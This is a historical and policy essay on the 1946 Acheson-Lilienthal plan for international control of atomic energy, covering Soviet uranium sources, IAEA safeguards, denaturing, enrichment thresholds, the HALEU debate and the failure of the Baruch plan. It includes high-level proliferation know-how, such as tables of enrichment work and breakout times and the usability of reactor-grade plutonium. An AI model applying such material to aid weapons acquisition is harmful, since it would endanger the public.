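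Some people doubted the geology even then. Franck and colleagues had thought it unsafe to rely on cornering the supply. An early study of the bomb, in ICAAD's online archive of nuclear documents, pointed out that prospectors had had little reason to look for uranium, since mining companies before the war had mostly wanted the radium found with it. The study called it "hardly conceivable" that all of Soviet territory held no more workable deposits. It added that mining the ore and extracting the uranium were a very small part of the cost of a bomb. A government that could afford enrichment plants and reactors could therefore afford to mine much worse ore than any company would.

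### Where the Soviet Union found its uranium

The Soviet Union was indeed short of uranium. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, describes geochemists who could not get money for prospecting until they found a practical use for uranium, which they could not do without more of it to experiment on. At the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tons of uranium. Nearly all the known deposits lay around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia, and most were scattered and poor. A large search in 1943 and 1944 found nothing new. In the spring of 1945 the secret police, who by then ran the mines, counted 430 tons of available ore.

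The Red Army's advance into central Europe eased the shortage. *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021), a review that draws on published Russian documents, reports that Soviet physicists found about 100 tonnes of partly refined uranium oxide in Germany. The Germans had made it from Belgian Congo ore after occupying Belgium, so the Trust's main source had supplied the Soviet project as well. Soviet troops also occupied the old mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia in August 1945. The richest uranium deposits in Europe were across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, although nobody knew this at the time, according to the Historical Association. Groves's letter four months later mentioned neither Czechoslovakia nor Germany.

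In 1946 the Soviet Union obtained 100.8 tonnes of uranium, counted as metal, including 62 tonnes from abroad. Supply was still tight. Ichikawa estimates that the country needed 200 tonnes for 1946 and 1947, three-quarters of it for the first experimental reactor and the first plutonium production reactor. Until 1950, imports from eastern Europe were sometimes three or four times as large as domestic output.

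Ore quality explains why the domestic mines contributed so little. The study in ICAAD's archive put the ores of Canada and the Congo at about 1 to 2% uranium. East German ore averaged 0.15% in 1948. Central Asian ore averaged 0.07% in 1946, and some Ukrainian ore only 0.05%. In 1946 the main Central Asian mining enterprise dug 18,000 tonnes of ore, which contained between 12 and 13 tonnes of uranium. The refineries recovered 56% of it on average, or 7 tonnes. The government funded the mining despite the low yield, used prison labour, and by October 1949 had more than 21,000 people working for that one enterprise.

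A monopoly of rich ore therefore held the Soviet Union back for a time, though nobody can say by how much, and the country still tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. It then turned out to have plenty of its own uranium. In the 1950s prospectors began carrying radiation detectors on trains, aeroplanes and helicopters, and from the middle of the decade they found one large deposit after another in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Ichikawa gives an estimate of about 1,400 tonnes for Soviet reserves in January 1947. By the mid-1960s the estimate was 265,000 tonnes. In 1970 the Soviet Union produced 17,500 tonnes, of which it used 1,800 for peaceful purposes.

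Barnard and colleagues could have answered that poor ore at least makes a secret mine harder to hide, which is a fair point about the 1940s. In 1951 the Central Asian enterprise had 11 mines, 8 chemical plants and some 32,000 employees, and every one of those mines would have been illegal under the plan. But from 1965 Soviet miners made full use of a method that needs far less digging, pumping a solution through the ore underground and recovering the uranium from the liquid. Uranium also occurs in phosphates, coal and mineral sands, which people mine for other reasons. With these sources the Authority would have faced a mild form of the clay problem, since a phosphate mine is not suspicious in itself.

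### Eight million tonnes

The standard count of the world's uranium is the "Red Book", which the NEA and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compile, mostly from figures that governments supply. The latest edition lists more than 8.1 million tonnes of identified uranium that miners could recover for less than $260 a kilogram, as of January 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026). NEA's *Sufficient uranium resources exist* gives the figure two years earlier as 7,934,500 tonnes, so the total grew even though mining continued.

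Mines produced 61,924 tonnes of uranium in 2024, the most since 2006. Campbell (2026), in *IAEA reports uranium resources adequate to meet growing nuclear fuel demand*, puts the needs of the world's 418 operating reactors at about 64,500 tonnes a year. At that rate the identified uranium would last about 125 years. The compilers expect it to cover even their highest forecast of demand up to 2050, provided that companies invest in new mines in time. Commercial supply can still run short, but a government needs very little uranium by comparison to make a few bombs.

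The geologists may well still be right that rich ore needs special conditions to form. The mistake was to infer that a determined government would need rich ore. Geology also limited access to uranium for less time than the consultants had hoped. They wanted arrangements that would stay valid for a decade or two, but the large Central Asian finds began about ten years after they wrote.

### From ore to fissile material

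In 1945 Groves assumed that an atomic energy project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. The world's mines now produce that much uranium in about 14 hours. To notice the loss of 100 tonnes in a year, an authority that owned every mine would have to account for the world's output to within about 0.16%, even though ore varies in quality from one truckload to the next.

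Stolen ore, however, needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb. A tonne of natural uranium contains only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and whoever has it needs an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a separation plant. There are far fewer of these plants than uranium deposits, and their products are compact enough to measure by the kilogram.

The IAEA's rules follow this logic. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints a set from 1968 that let a state ask for small holdings to be exempt from safeguards, the agency's accounting and inspection. The limit for plutonium and enriched uranium together was 1 kilogram, but uranium counted for less the lower its enrichment. At 20% or more, the agency multiplied the weight by the enrichment. Below 20%, it multiplied the weight by five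 times the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram of 5% uranium counted as only 0.0125 kilograms. If a state held just one kind of material, the limits worked out like this:

| Material | Most that a state could hold exempt |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 1.1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 5 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 80 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10,000 kg |
| Thorium | 20,000 kg |

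Kilogram for kilogram, the agency treated plutonium as ten thousand times as important as natural uranium.

The agreements that the IAEA began making with states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s went further and left mining out of full safeguards. According to a 2015 article from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. For decades the agency took this to mean when uranium leaves a conversion plant, which turns it into the gas that enrichment plants use. Before that point, states had to report only exports and imports of uranium for nuclear use. At one Canadian refinery, tens of thousands of drums of yellowcake, the concentrate that mills make from ore, were not under full safeguards.

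This left a gap for any government that had both a source of ore and a hidden plant to process it. According to the Stimson Center, several states that sought weapons obtained uranium through such loopholes. The IAEA has since extended its controls closer to the mine. Under the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement it introduced in 1997, participating states must report their uranium and thorium holdings every year. In 2003 the agency began full accounting at an earlier stage of refining. By 2015 it was preparing to include some yellowcake, because suppliers had begun to advertise yellowcake pure enough to make into fuel without further refining.

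## Telling safe nuclear activities from dangerous ones

In 1946 the consultants proposed to take dangerous nuclear work away from nations altogether, so they had to say which work was dangerous and which work a nation could keep. The IAEA has since faced a narrower version of this question in deciding at what point between the mine and the reactor uranium becomes worth guarding closely.

### Why nations had to keep something

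If the Authority had controlled all nuclear activities, there would have been no need to separate the safe ones from the dangerous ones. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants rejected such a total monopoly because it "would be hard to live under". It would have disrupted American industry, and they feared that the plan would eventually lose support because of the irritation this caused. They also expected a monopoly to breed some of the suspicion and deceit they had objected to in a system of national plants and international inspectors. Finally, they worried that the Authority might become insular and bureaucratic if no independent experts worked outside it.

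The Acheson–Lilienthal report counted an activity as safe if, under light supervision, it was "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", regardless of its operators' intentions or any government's promises. The safe activities, which the report proposed to leave open, included some of the most promising uses of atomic energy.

The consultants classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of the three main problems of making a bomb, and they included plants that could do so only after "subtle alterations". They counted uranium mining as dangerous, even though a mine is useless to a bomb-maker who has no plant to process the ore, because a government could get the other pieces separately. The list also included prospecting for and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium, as well as enrichment, the production and extraction of plutonium, and weapons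 research.

Many reactors fell somewhere between a hospital laboratory and a bomb factory. For these the consultants asked how much fissile material an installation used or made, and whether someone had denatured it, meaning mixed in another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb. Their answers fit into a small table:

| | Too little for a bomb | Enough for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Denatured | Safe | Safe with some supervision |
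| Not denatured | Safe with some supervision | Dangerous |

Radioactive tracers were the clearest case on the safe list. Doctors and scientists follow these small amounts of radioactive material through a body or a chemical process, and the consultants saw no reason to limit them. Small research reactors running on denatured fuel came next. They could supply intense radiation for experiments and make radioactive materials that decay too quickly to ship from a distant plant. Even the combined fuel of many such reactors would not give anyone a practical way to make a weapon.

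The consultants called the third entry, large power reactors burning denatured fuel, "more marginal". To turn one to military use, a government would have to shut it down, remove the radioactive waste products from the fuel, separate out the denaturant and build plants to make weapons. These steps were the basis for the consultants' estimate that making a few bombs would take two or three years. They thought the work so difficult and conspicuous that modest supervision of the reactor's design, construction and operation would be enough.

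Nations could not have run these reactors without the Authority, because only dangerous plants, which the Authority would own, could make the fuel. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt of safe reactor capacity would need about one kilowatt of dangerous capacity to supply its fuel. The dangerous reactors would also generate power, so if atomic power became a large industry, the Authority would own about half of it. The other half was the main commercial benefit that the plan offered to everyone else, and it depended on denaturing.

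### Denaturing and the statement of 9 April

Isotopes of an element behave alike in chemical reactions, so they are hard to separate chemically once mixed. Recovering the original material takes a plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, but smaller.

The consultants wrote in March that no known method would make an effective explosive from denatured material without first removing the denaturant. They doubted that more ingenious methods would change this, but admitted that such methods did not seem impossible in principle. They could not publish the technical facts behind the claim, so most readers could not check it. Time magazine called the key sentence both "cryptic" and "the heart & soul" of the report.

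Twelve days after publishing the report on 28 March, the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists and engineers, whom Groves had called together to settle the public argument. The group included Oppenheimer and Thomas, who had helped write the report, and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. The group wrote that denaturing "cannot of itself eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare", and that the report had never claimed it could.

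The statement was less reassuring than the report. The twelve estimated that a government would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had a plant. They added that in some cases denatured material could still make a weapon, though a much less effective one. They thought it unwise to count on denaturing for even one year's delay unless there was good reason to believe that no separation plants existed.

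So denaturing could delay bomb-making only if somebody else controlled enrichment. The plan gave the Authority control of all enrichment, and the twelve still expected denaturing to "play a helpful part" within it. But denaturing offers much less protection when nations own enrichment plants.

### Plutonium from power reactors

The denaturants for plutonium are other plutonium isotopes, which build up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time, as it normally does when the operator wants cheap electricity. They give off extra neutrons and heat, which make a crude bomb less reliable. According to Nuclear Policy 101's lecture notes, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, the consultants at first thought these isotopes would make plutonium from power reactors useless for weapons. Several of their scientific advisers already knew that better weapon designs might overcome the problem.

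The US government later confirmed that weapons can be made from "reactor-grade" plutonium, the kind that power reactors normally produce. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), in *Science*, quote a 1997 Energy Department assessment which concluded that a state, or even a non-state group, could make such a weapon with designs no more sophisticated than those of the first atomic bombs. The department has also released information about an underground test of a weapon containing reactor-grade plutonium.

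This removed much of the reason for treating denatured plutonium as safe. The IAEA's 1968 exemption rules set a single limit for plutonium, regardless of its isotopic mix.

Today's power reactors differ from the ones on the consultants' safe list. Those were to contain no uranium or thorium beyond the fuel itself, so that they would use up fissile material and make none. Modern fuel is usually at least 95% uranium-238, and some of that turns into plutonium while the reactor runs. A government must extract the plutonium before it can use it in a weapon, so the main barrier between an ordinary power reactor and a bomb is the lack of a separation plant. The consultants would not have let any nation own such a plant.

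### The 20% limit for uranium

Denaturing has worked better for uranium, where it means diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238. If the mixture is dilute enough, no quantity of it will explode. Kemp and colleagues put ordinary reactor fuel, which is 3 to 5% uranium-235, safely in that range, but it is difficult to decide where the range ends.

When the United States began exporting research reactors in 1954 under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, American officials had to decide how highly enriched the exported uranium could be. Buyers wanted the highest enrichment they could get, because it makes a reactor smaller and more useful. According to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, Los Alamos advised that uranium enriched to 10% was unsuitable for any practical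 weapon. Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, reported this advice and recommended exporting nothing above 20%. Between 10 and 20%, a country could have a limited amount, which fell from 100 kilograms at 10% to 31 kilograms at 20%.

This was close to the consultants' test, which had covered both quality and quantity. But the Commission later dropped the limit on quantity and kept only the percentage. The IAEA classed everything below 20% as "indirect use" material, meaning a government would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the same figure in its security rules.

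The regulators' reasons for setting aside the original advice are unclear because the details remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that research reactors held too little of this uranium to matter. They also suggest that the industry representatives who advised the government expected future reactors to run on plutonium, which would have made the uranium seem a minor risk by comparison. J. Carson Mark, who had led the weapon designers at Los Alamos for decades, told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10% could be used in weapons.

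The United States and the Soviet Union also ignored the 20% limit during the Cold War. To court allies, they supplied research reactors fuelled by uranium enriched above 90% to about forty countries without nuclear weapons. After India's nuclear test in 1974, they applied the limit again to new exports. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and Russia began converting the old reactors to fuel enriched to 19.75%, just under the limit. IPFM attributes the conversions to fear of nuclear terrorism.

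### How much work is left at each level

The enrichment percentage of a stock of uranium understates how close it is to being usable in a bomb. By the time uranium reaches 20% enrichment, nearly all the work of enriching it to weapons grade is done.

Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. An ideal plant that lost none of them would reach 5% uranium-235 by removing 860 atoms of uranium-238, leaving 140 atoms in all. Reaching 20% would mean removing another 105, and reaching 60% another 23. Going from there to 90%, known as weapons-grade, would mean removing only about 4 more. Real plants do lose some uranium-235, and the effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but most of it still goes into the early stages.

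Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units, which combine the number of machines, their power and the time they run. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, calculated that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had taken about 55,330 units to produce. Raising it to 90% would take another 564, so about 99% of the work was already done. If the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, the standard formula gives roughly 70% of the work as done when uranium reaches 5% enrichment, and roughly 90% when it reaches 20%.

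These shares can be turned into warning times. Suppose that a government's plant would need a year to make one bomb's worth of 90% uranium from natural uranium, and that the government already holds enough partly enriched uranium to start from:

| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Enrichment time left |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | None | 12 months |
| Uranium at 5% | About 70% | About 3½ months |
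| Uranium at 20% | About 90% | About 5 weeks |
| Uranium at 60% | About 99% | About 4 days |

The times cover only the part of the warning that depends on the fuel. They exclude the time needed for any changes to the plant and for making a weapon from the product. Estimates for Iran also fell. According to the Arms Control Association, under the limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement Iran would have needed at least 12 months to make enough material for one weapon. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* later put the time to make enough for five at about one week.

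The 20% limit was meant to separate uranium that can go straight into a weapon from uranium that cannot. It does not preserve warning time in a country with an enrichment plant, because about nine-tenths of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 20%. The consultants avoided this problem by classing all enrichment as dangerous, with no percentage below which a nation could do it. Nuclear Policy 101 points out that present rules let a state enrich uranium, extract plutonium and keep stocks of both.

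### The dispute over fuel just under 20%

For decades almost nobody needed large amounts of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20%, but many of the new reactors that companies want to build use it as fuel. It is called high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Most designers prefer it at 19.75% because more uranium-235 makes nearly every design problem easier. A single reactor may hold from hundreds of kilograms to several tonnes of it.

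In June 2024 Kemp and four colleagues argued in *Science* that this had made the 20% limit unsafe. One of them, Richard Garwin, had worked on the design of the first hydrogen bomb. From published data, the group estimated that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon, so one power reactor might contain enough for a bomb. They asked Congress to order a new study by the weapons laboratories, with an independent review. On the evidence available, they favoured keeping power reactor fuel below 10 to 12% enrichment. If companies used more highly enriched fuel, they said, operators should guard large amounts as strictly as highly enriched uranium. Present rules require early detection of a theft of HALEU, while the stricter rules require guards to prevent one.

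The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied in a September open letter that research reactors around the world had used such fuel for more than 60 years without any evidence of attempted diversion. It said that building a working explosive from the fuel would be highly complex, and impossible with some types. The Society also objected to the United States changing an international standard by itself, and to naming a new limit before anyone had done the study the article called for.

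Kemp, Lyman and Frank von Hippel, a co-founder of IPFM, answered a shorter version of the letter in *Science* in January 2025. Maize reports in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that they argued the existing standards came from a time when only research reactors used the fuel, and in small quantities. They also said that American studies had historically preceded and informed the international rules, as in the 1950s.

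They are right about the safety record. Sixty years without a known diversion is good evidence about research reactors, but little evidence about reactors that hold a hundred times as much fuel. The Society fairly objected to another part of the article, a warning that countries with this fuel would be "only days away from a bomb", since the article gives no calculation of how long a government would need to turn reactor fuel into a finished weapon.

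The central technical question, whether high-assay low-enriched uranium can be used directly in a weapon, is hard to settle in public because the best evidence is secret. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, notes that published reports from the US national laboratories describe direct use as impractical but not impossible. Lyman proposes stricter protection for any stock containing about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235. Even if direct use were impossible, a government with an enrichment plant would gain from a large stock of this fuel, because 90% of the enrichment work needed for a weapon would already be done.

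Both sides wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, to evaluate the risk. Hruby (2025), the NNSA's head at the time, replied in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* that the agency had regularly evaluated the fuel, mostly in classified reports, and was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies.

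Meanwhile, the Energy Department has awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build capacity for making HALEU, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. In *DNN Sentinel* (2026), NNSA's nonproliferation office describes diluting surplus highly enriched uranium into HALEU for industry. This is much like the denaturing the consultants imagined, and it makes the bomb material safer, but the two sides disagree about whether it makes the material safe enough.

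### A line that will not stay fixed

The consultants expected arguments like this one. They warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move, and gave denaturing as an example, since a new discovery might make denatured material usable in weapons.

Fuel can also move closer to the line for commercial reasons, without any new discovery. In September 2026 the French company Framatome announced the first commercial contract to refuel an operating power reactor with uranium enriched above the usual 5% (nuclear-news, *Framatome secures first contract for higher enriched fuel*, 2026). Two months earlier, American regulators had raised the enrichment limit at its plant from 6.5% to 10%. Kemp and colleagues would accept all of these levels, but enriching uranium to 10% already takes more than four-fifths of the effort needed to reach weapons-grade.

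Sometimes a material that was on neither list becomes important, as lithium did. Its isotope lithium-6 turned out to be useful in hydrogen bombs and for making tritium, and designers of fusion power plants now want it for fuel. In *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* (2026), fusion researchers ask whether lithium could be enriched enough for a power plant but still be far from what a weapon needs. They do not know where that level would be, and mention 20% and 60% as possible limits that would have very different effects on reactor designs. Controls that rely on lists of chemicals or DNA sequences also need revising when unlisted items become important.

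The consultants saw this as a reason to give the Authority its own laboratories. They wrote that no control agency could "deserve confidence" unless it was qualified to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous activities. Deciding whether uranium enriched to 12% can make a bomb requires knowledge of bomb design, which the Authority would have gained by doing the research on explosives itself.

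The Authority would not have been a disinterested judge, however, because the consultants also wanted it to develop atomic power. They thought its staff would then understand the technology well enough to notice misuse. The Energy Department is in a similar position. Kemp and colleagues say it has a conflict of interest because it pays for the new fuel and would also assess its dangers. They propose that outside experts with security clearances check the department's conclusions and publish an unclassified summary.

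## International ownership instead of inspection, and why it was refused

Like most people who thought seriously about controlling the bomb in 1945, the consultants first looked for a good system of inspection. A treaty would outlaw atomic weapons, nations would keep their own nuclear industries, and international inspectors would check that nobody cheated. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explained that the facts had ruled this out. The reasons shaped the plan the consultants proposed instead, which was an Authority with its own mines and plants.

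### The case against inspection alone

The consultants all agreed that a ban enforced only by inspectors offered "no prospect of security against atomic warfare". They called inspection a vital part of any system, but objected to letting governments make fissile material and then sending inspectors to find out what it was for.

Because peaceful and military work overlap for most of the way from ore to bomb, an inspector could watch a weapons programme for years without seeing anything illegal. A committee of Manhattan Project experts under Manson Benedict studied what inspection would require and advised the consultants. They concluded that every stage on every route to a bomb needed some control, because no outside check at a single point would be reliable enough.

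The consultants also expected inspectors to lag behind the technology. An agency that only inspects does no research, so it learns about new processes late, and operators may be hiding the discoveries that would help them evade it. The consultants wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that "one cannot look intelligently" for a device if one has never heard of the principle behind it. Physicists had discovered fission only in 1938, and the consultants expected rapid change.

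Staffing looked just as hard. By one estimate, it would take 300 inspectors to guard against diversion at a single nationally run diffusion plant, which enriched uranium by pumping gas through barriers. Ten such plants would need 3,000, not counting inspectors for mines and reactors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, technologists and probably students were working. The consultants doubted that able people would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith, which they called an "immense and dreary task". They also thought Americans would resent foreigners prying into their factories as much as anyone else would.

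The consultants' main objection to inspection was political. Every inspection would challenge a government's honesty in front of its own citizens, and sooner or later somebody would threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it. Each nation would be building a nuclear industry that it could turn to weapons, and would know that its rivals were doing the same. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme itself. The consultants thought competition for uranium would be much fiercer than competition for oil, and that no amount of technical skill could make inspection work under such pressure.

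The danger that inspectors would fall behind is partly a matter of money, since an inspectorate can run laboratories and hire good engineers. The political objection is more serious, but in 1946 it was an untested prediction, because nobody had yet inspected a nuclear industry. The IAEA later inspected nuclear industries in countries that kept their own plants, so its record is the best test of that prediction.

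### What ownership changes

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed making national enrichment of uranium illegal whatever its motive. Under a treaty that allows peaceful use, a national enrichment plant is legal, and so is its product until somebody puts it into a bomb. If only the Authority may enrich uranium, a national plant breaks the rules as soon as construction starts, years before its product could go into a bomb. An inspector, a defector or a suspicious neighbour would only have to show that the plant existed.

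The Authority would have other advantages over a police force because it would design and run the plants. It could choose an enrichment method partly because the method was easy to audit, and lay out the buildings so that theft was hard to hide. Its engineers would visit licensed power reactors to give technical advice, and the consultants expected them to notice more than an inspector would. The Authority would also produce and license power, so it would know a good deal about where electricity was going, which is useful because separation plants use so much electricity.

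The Authority would not have had the right to enter every building in the world. The consultants suggested that if it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to let the Authority in. They admitted that this raised "a host of questions". One is what would happen if the government refused. A refusal would presumably have counted as a warning, but the consultants did not say so.

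Under international ownership, someone would still have to make sure that the Authority's own employees didn't divert material to their home governments, which would take a great deal of checking in a large plant. If the staff were loyal to the Authority, this would be easier than inspecting plants it didn't own, because managers would cooperate with the auditors instead of obstructing them. The consultants hoped to get loyal staff by recruiting from many nations and offering interesting work.

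### Strategic balance

In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that other nations could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. It therefore proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stocks among the nations, under a plan that the charter might lay down. Military considerations would decide which countries got the dangerous plants. A host government could choose the site within its borders and would receive the power generated there. Countries might bid against each other for the safer reactors.

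If a government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would still have the plants on theirs and a year or more of warning. A government could deny diverting a little material from its own plant, or blame errors in the accounts, but it would have no innocent reason to expel the Authority's staff. The consultants wanted signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid" because they were thinking about public opinion in countries that might have to respond.

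To create this balance, the Authority would have built plants on Soviet soil while Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their own. The Soviet Union could then have seized the plants at any time and had a bomb within about a year. The consultants accepted this risk because they expected the American monopoly to end anyway. The balance also protected mainly the major powers, since a small country with no plants would have had little to fall back on if its neighbour seized some.

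### Who gives up what first

On the order of steps, the consultants insisted only that control of raw materials come first. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said the United States would eventually have to close or hand over Oak Ridge, Hanford, Los Alamos, its fissile material and its bombs, but left the dates to negotiation. The consultants reasoned that the timetable might decide whether nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked.

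The consultants had reassured American readers that the United States would keep its advantage if the plan broke down partway. A Soviet reader could see the same fact as a reason to refuse.

### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

On 18 March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the UN commission. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing after receiving written assurance that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. Baruch resented the publication of the consultants' report and did not want to be a "messenger boy" for it. He chose as his colleagues three men from banking and a mining engineer. The consultants and Acheson's committee declined to go on working under him, partly because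 they wanted to be free to criticise.

Baruch presented the American proposal on 14 June in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority, its monopoly of dangerous work and the strategic distribution of plants. His largest addition was punishment for offences that included possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property and running a dangerous project without a licence. Most of these were the consultants' danger signals, which he proposed to make international crimes with penalties fixed in advance.

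The UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto a penalty, so Baruch wanted no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He proposed that the United States wait until the control system was working and nations had agreed on the punishments before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

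Baruch also weakened the Authority's control over raw materials. The Authority was to have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with the form of control depending on the deposit. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written with AI in mind, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) take this to mean that private companies would do the mining and refining. Baruch was less specific in his speech, but he did ask for as little interference as possible with private business.

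Delegates applauded the speech, then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with a draft treaty to ban the bomb (United Nations, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, 1946). He wanted the ban first and a system of control afterwards.

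| | The consultants | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority, as owner | The Authority, as owner or manager | National governments |
| First step | Control of raw materials | Agreement on a control system, then a survey of raw materials | A treaty banning the bomb |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | On a schedule to be negotiated | Once the control system works | Within three months |
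| Punishment | Mostly left open | International penalties, with no veto | National laws, and Security Council sanctions subject to the veto |

The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that Gromyko told a closed meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that no inspection could guarantee peace. The consultants would have agreed that inspection could not guarantee peace, but they had concluded that the world needed something stronger, while Gromyko concluded that it should rely on cooperation between governments.

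### The votes and the impasse

That autumn the commission's scientific committee reported that it had found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. It did not consider whether governments would accept such control. Wu notes that the Soviet member called the findings "hypothetical and conditional" because the Americans had supplied so little information.

The Soviet position then moved slightly towards inspection, though not towards international ownership. The historian David Holloway describes the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using documents from Stalin's papers. In October a physicist advising the Soviet delegation warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection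 bodies, and Stalin agreed. Holloway cautions that this does not mean either man wanted an agreement or thought one possible.

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based largely on the American proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the text included Baruch's ban on the veto, and that Gromyko said the ban violated the UN Charter. The commission also accepted the consultants' central argument. According to the text Gromyko sent to Moscow, published by the Wilson Center, a treaty outlawing the bomb was essential but could not protect nations unless it was part of a wider system of control.

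The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. Baruch resigned, and in March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the commission. The Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments, which the commission rejected. In September the commission passed a second report by ten votes to one, with the Soviet Union now voting against and Poland abstaining, but the Council was busy with Palestine and Kashmir and never took it up. In its third report, on 7 May 1948, the commission said that it had reached an impasse.

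According to the United Nations record, Soviet delegates complained in the Security Council that after almost two years the commission should at least have produced a treaty banning the bomb. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in the autumn by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The talks stopped in November 1949, a few weeks after the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. U.S. State Department records from 1950 show that officials had still not worked out the stages of the transition in detail.

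### Why the plan failed

Baruch got much of the blame, some of it from his own side. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought his campaign against the veto pointless. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, explained why in a letter that became public in September 1946. He wrote that if a nation broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and no Security Council vote could stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto mattered little, and suggest that Baruch had stressed it so much in public that he could no longer drop the issue.

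So Baruch lost goodwill over a clause that would have made little difference. But his changes sank the plan only if Stalin would have accepted the original. The consultants' version would also have sent foreign geologists across Soviet territory, put Soviet mines under an international body and ended the Soviet bomb programme, while the United States kept its bombs for an unknown number of years. It is also hard to blame the refusal on one clause, because in July 1946 Gromyko said the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

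Good evidence suggests that Stalin would have refused any version of the plan. His crash programme was already seven months old when the consultants finished, and he opposed letting foreign missions work in the Soviet Union. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. Holloway's Wilson Center article quotes this along with Gromyko's next sentence, that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This is a late recollection of another man's intentions, and by its account Stalin's refusal depended partly on what he expected of the Americans. The United States never tested him by offering to stop making bombs at the start of the process.

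Wallace also objected to the order of steps. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before it decided "whether we want to continue to play the game". *Pravda* made much the same point in its first detailed attack on the plan, asking why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the transition. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what it wanted in the early stages and then withdraw, losing little.

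This is the strongest criticism of the American terms, although "unfair by design" goes too far. Starting with raw materials had a technical justification, and no state had opposed the UN resolution that created the commission and called for separate stages. But the United States had no technical reason to keep making bombs in the meantime. A State Department plan of December 1945 had even allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an Energy Department history, American officials wanted to keep the bomb until controls were in place because they saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe while American forces there were going home.

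Gromyko's timetable favored the Soviet Union instead. It would have disarmed the United States within three months, before inspectors could establish whether anyone was secretly building a bomb. A fair sequence of steps was hard to find because only one country had bombs to dismantle. Any survey of the Soviet Union thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb, and several American generals and writers were openly calling for a preventive attack.

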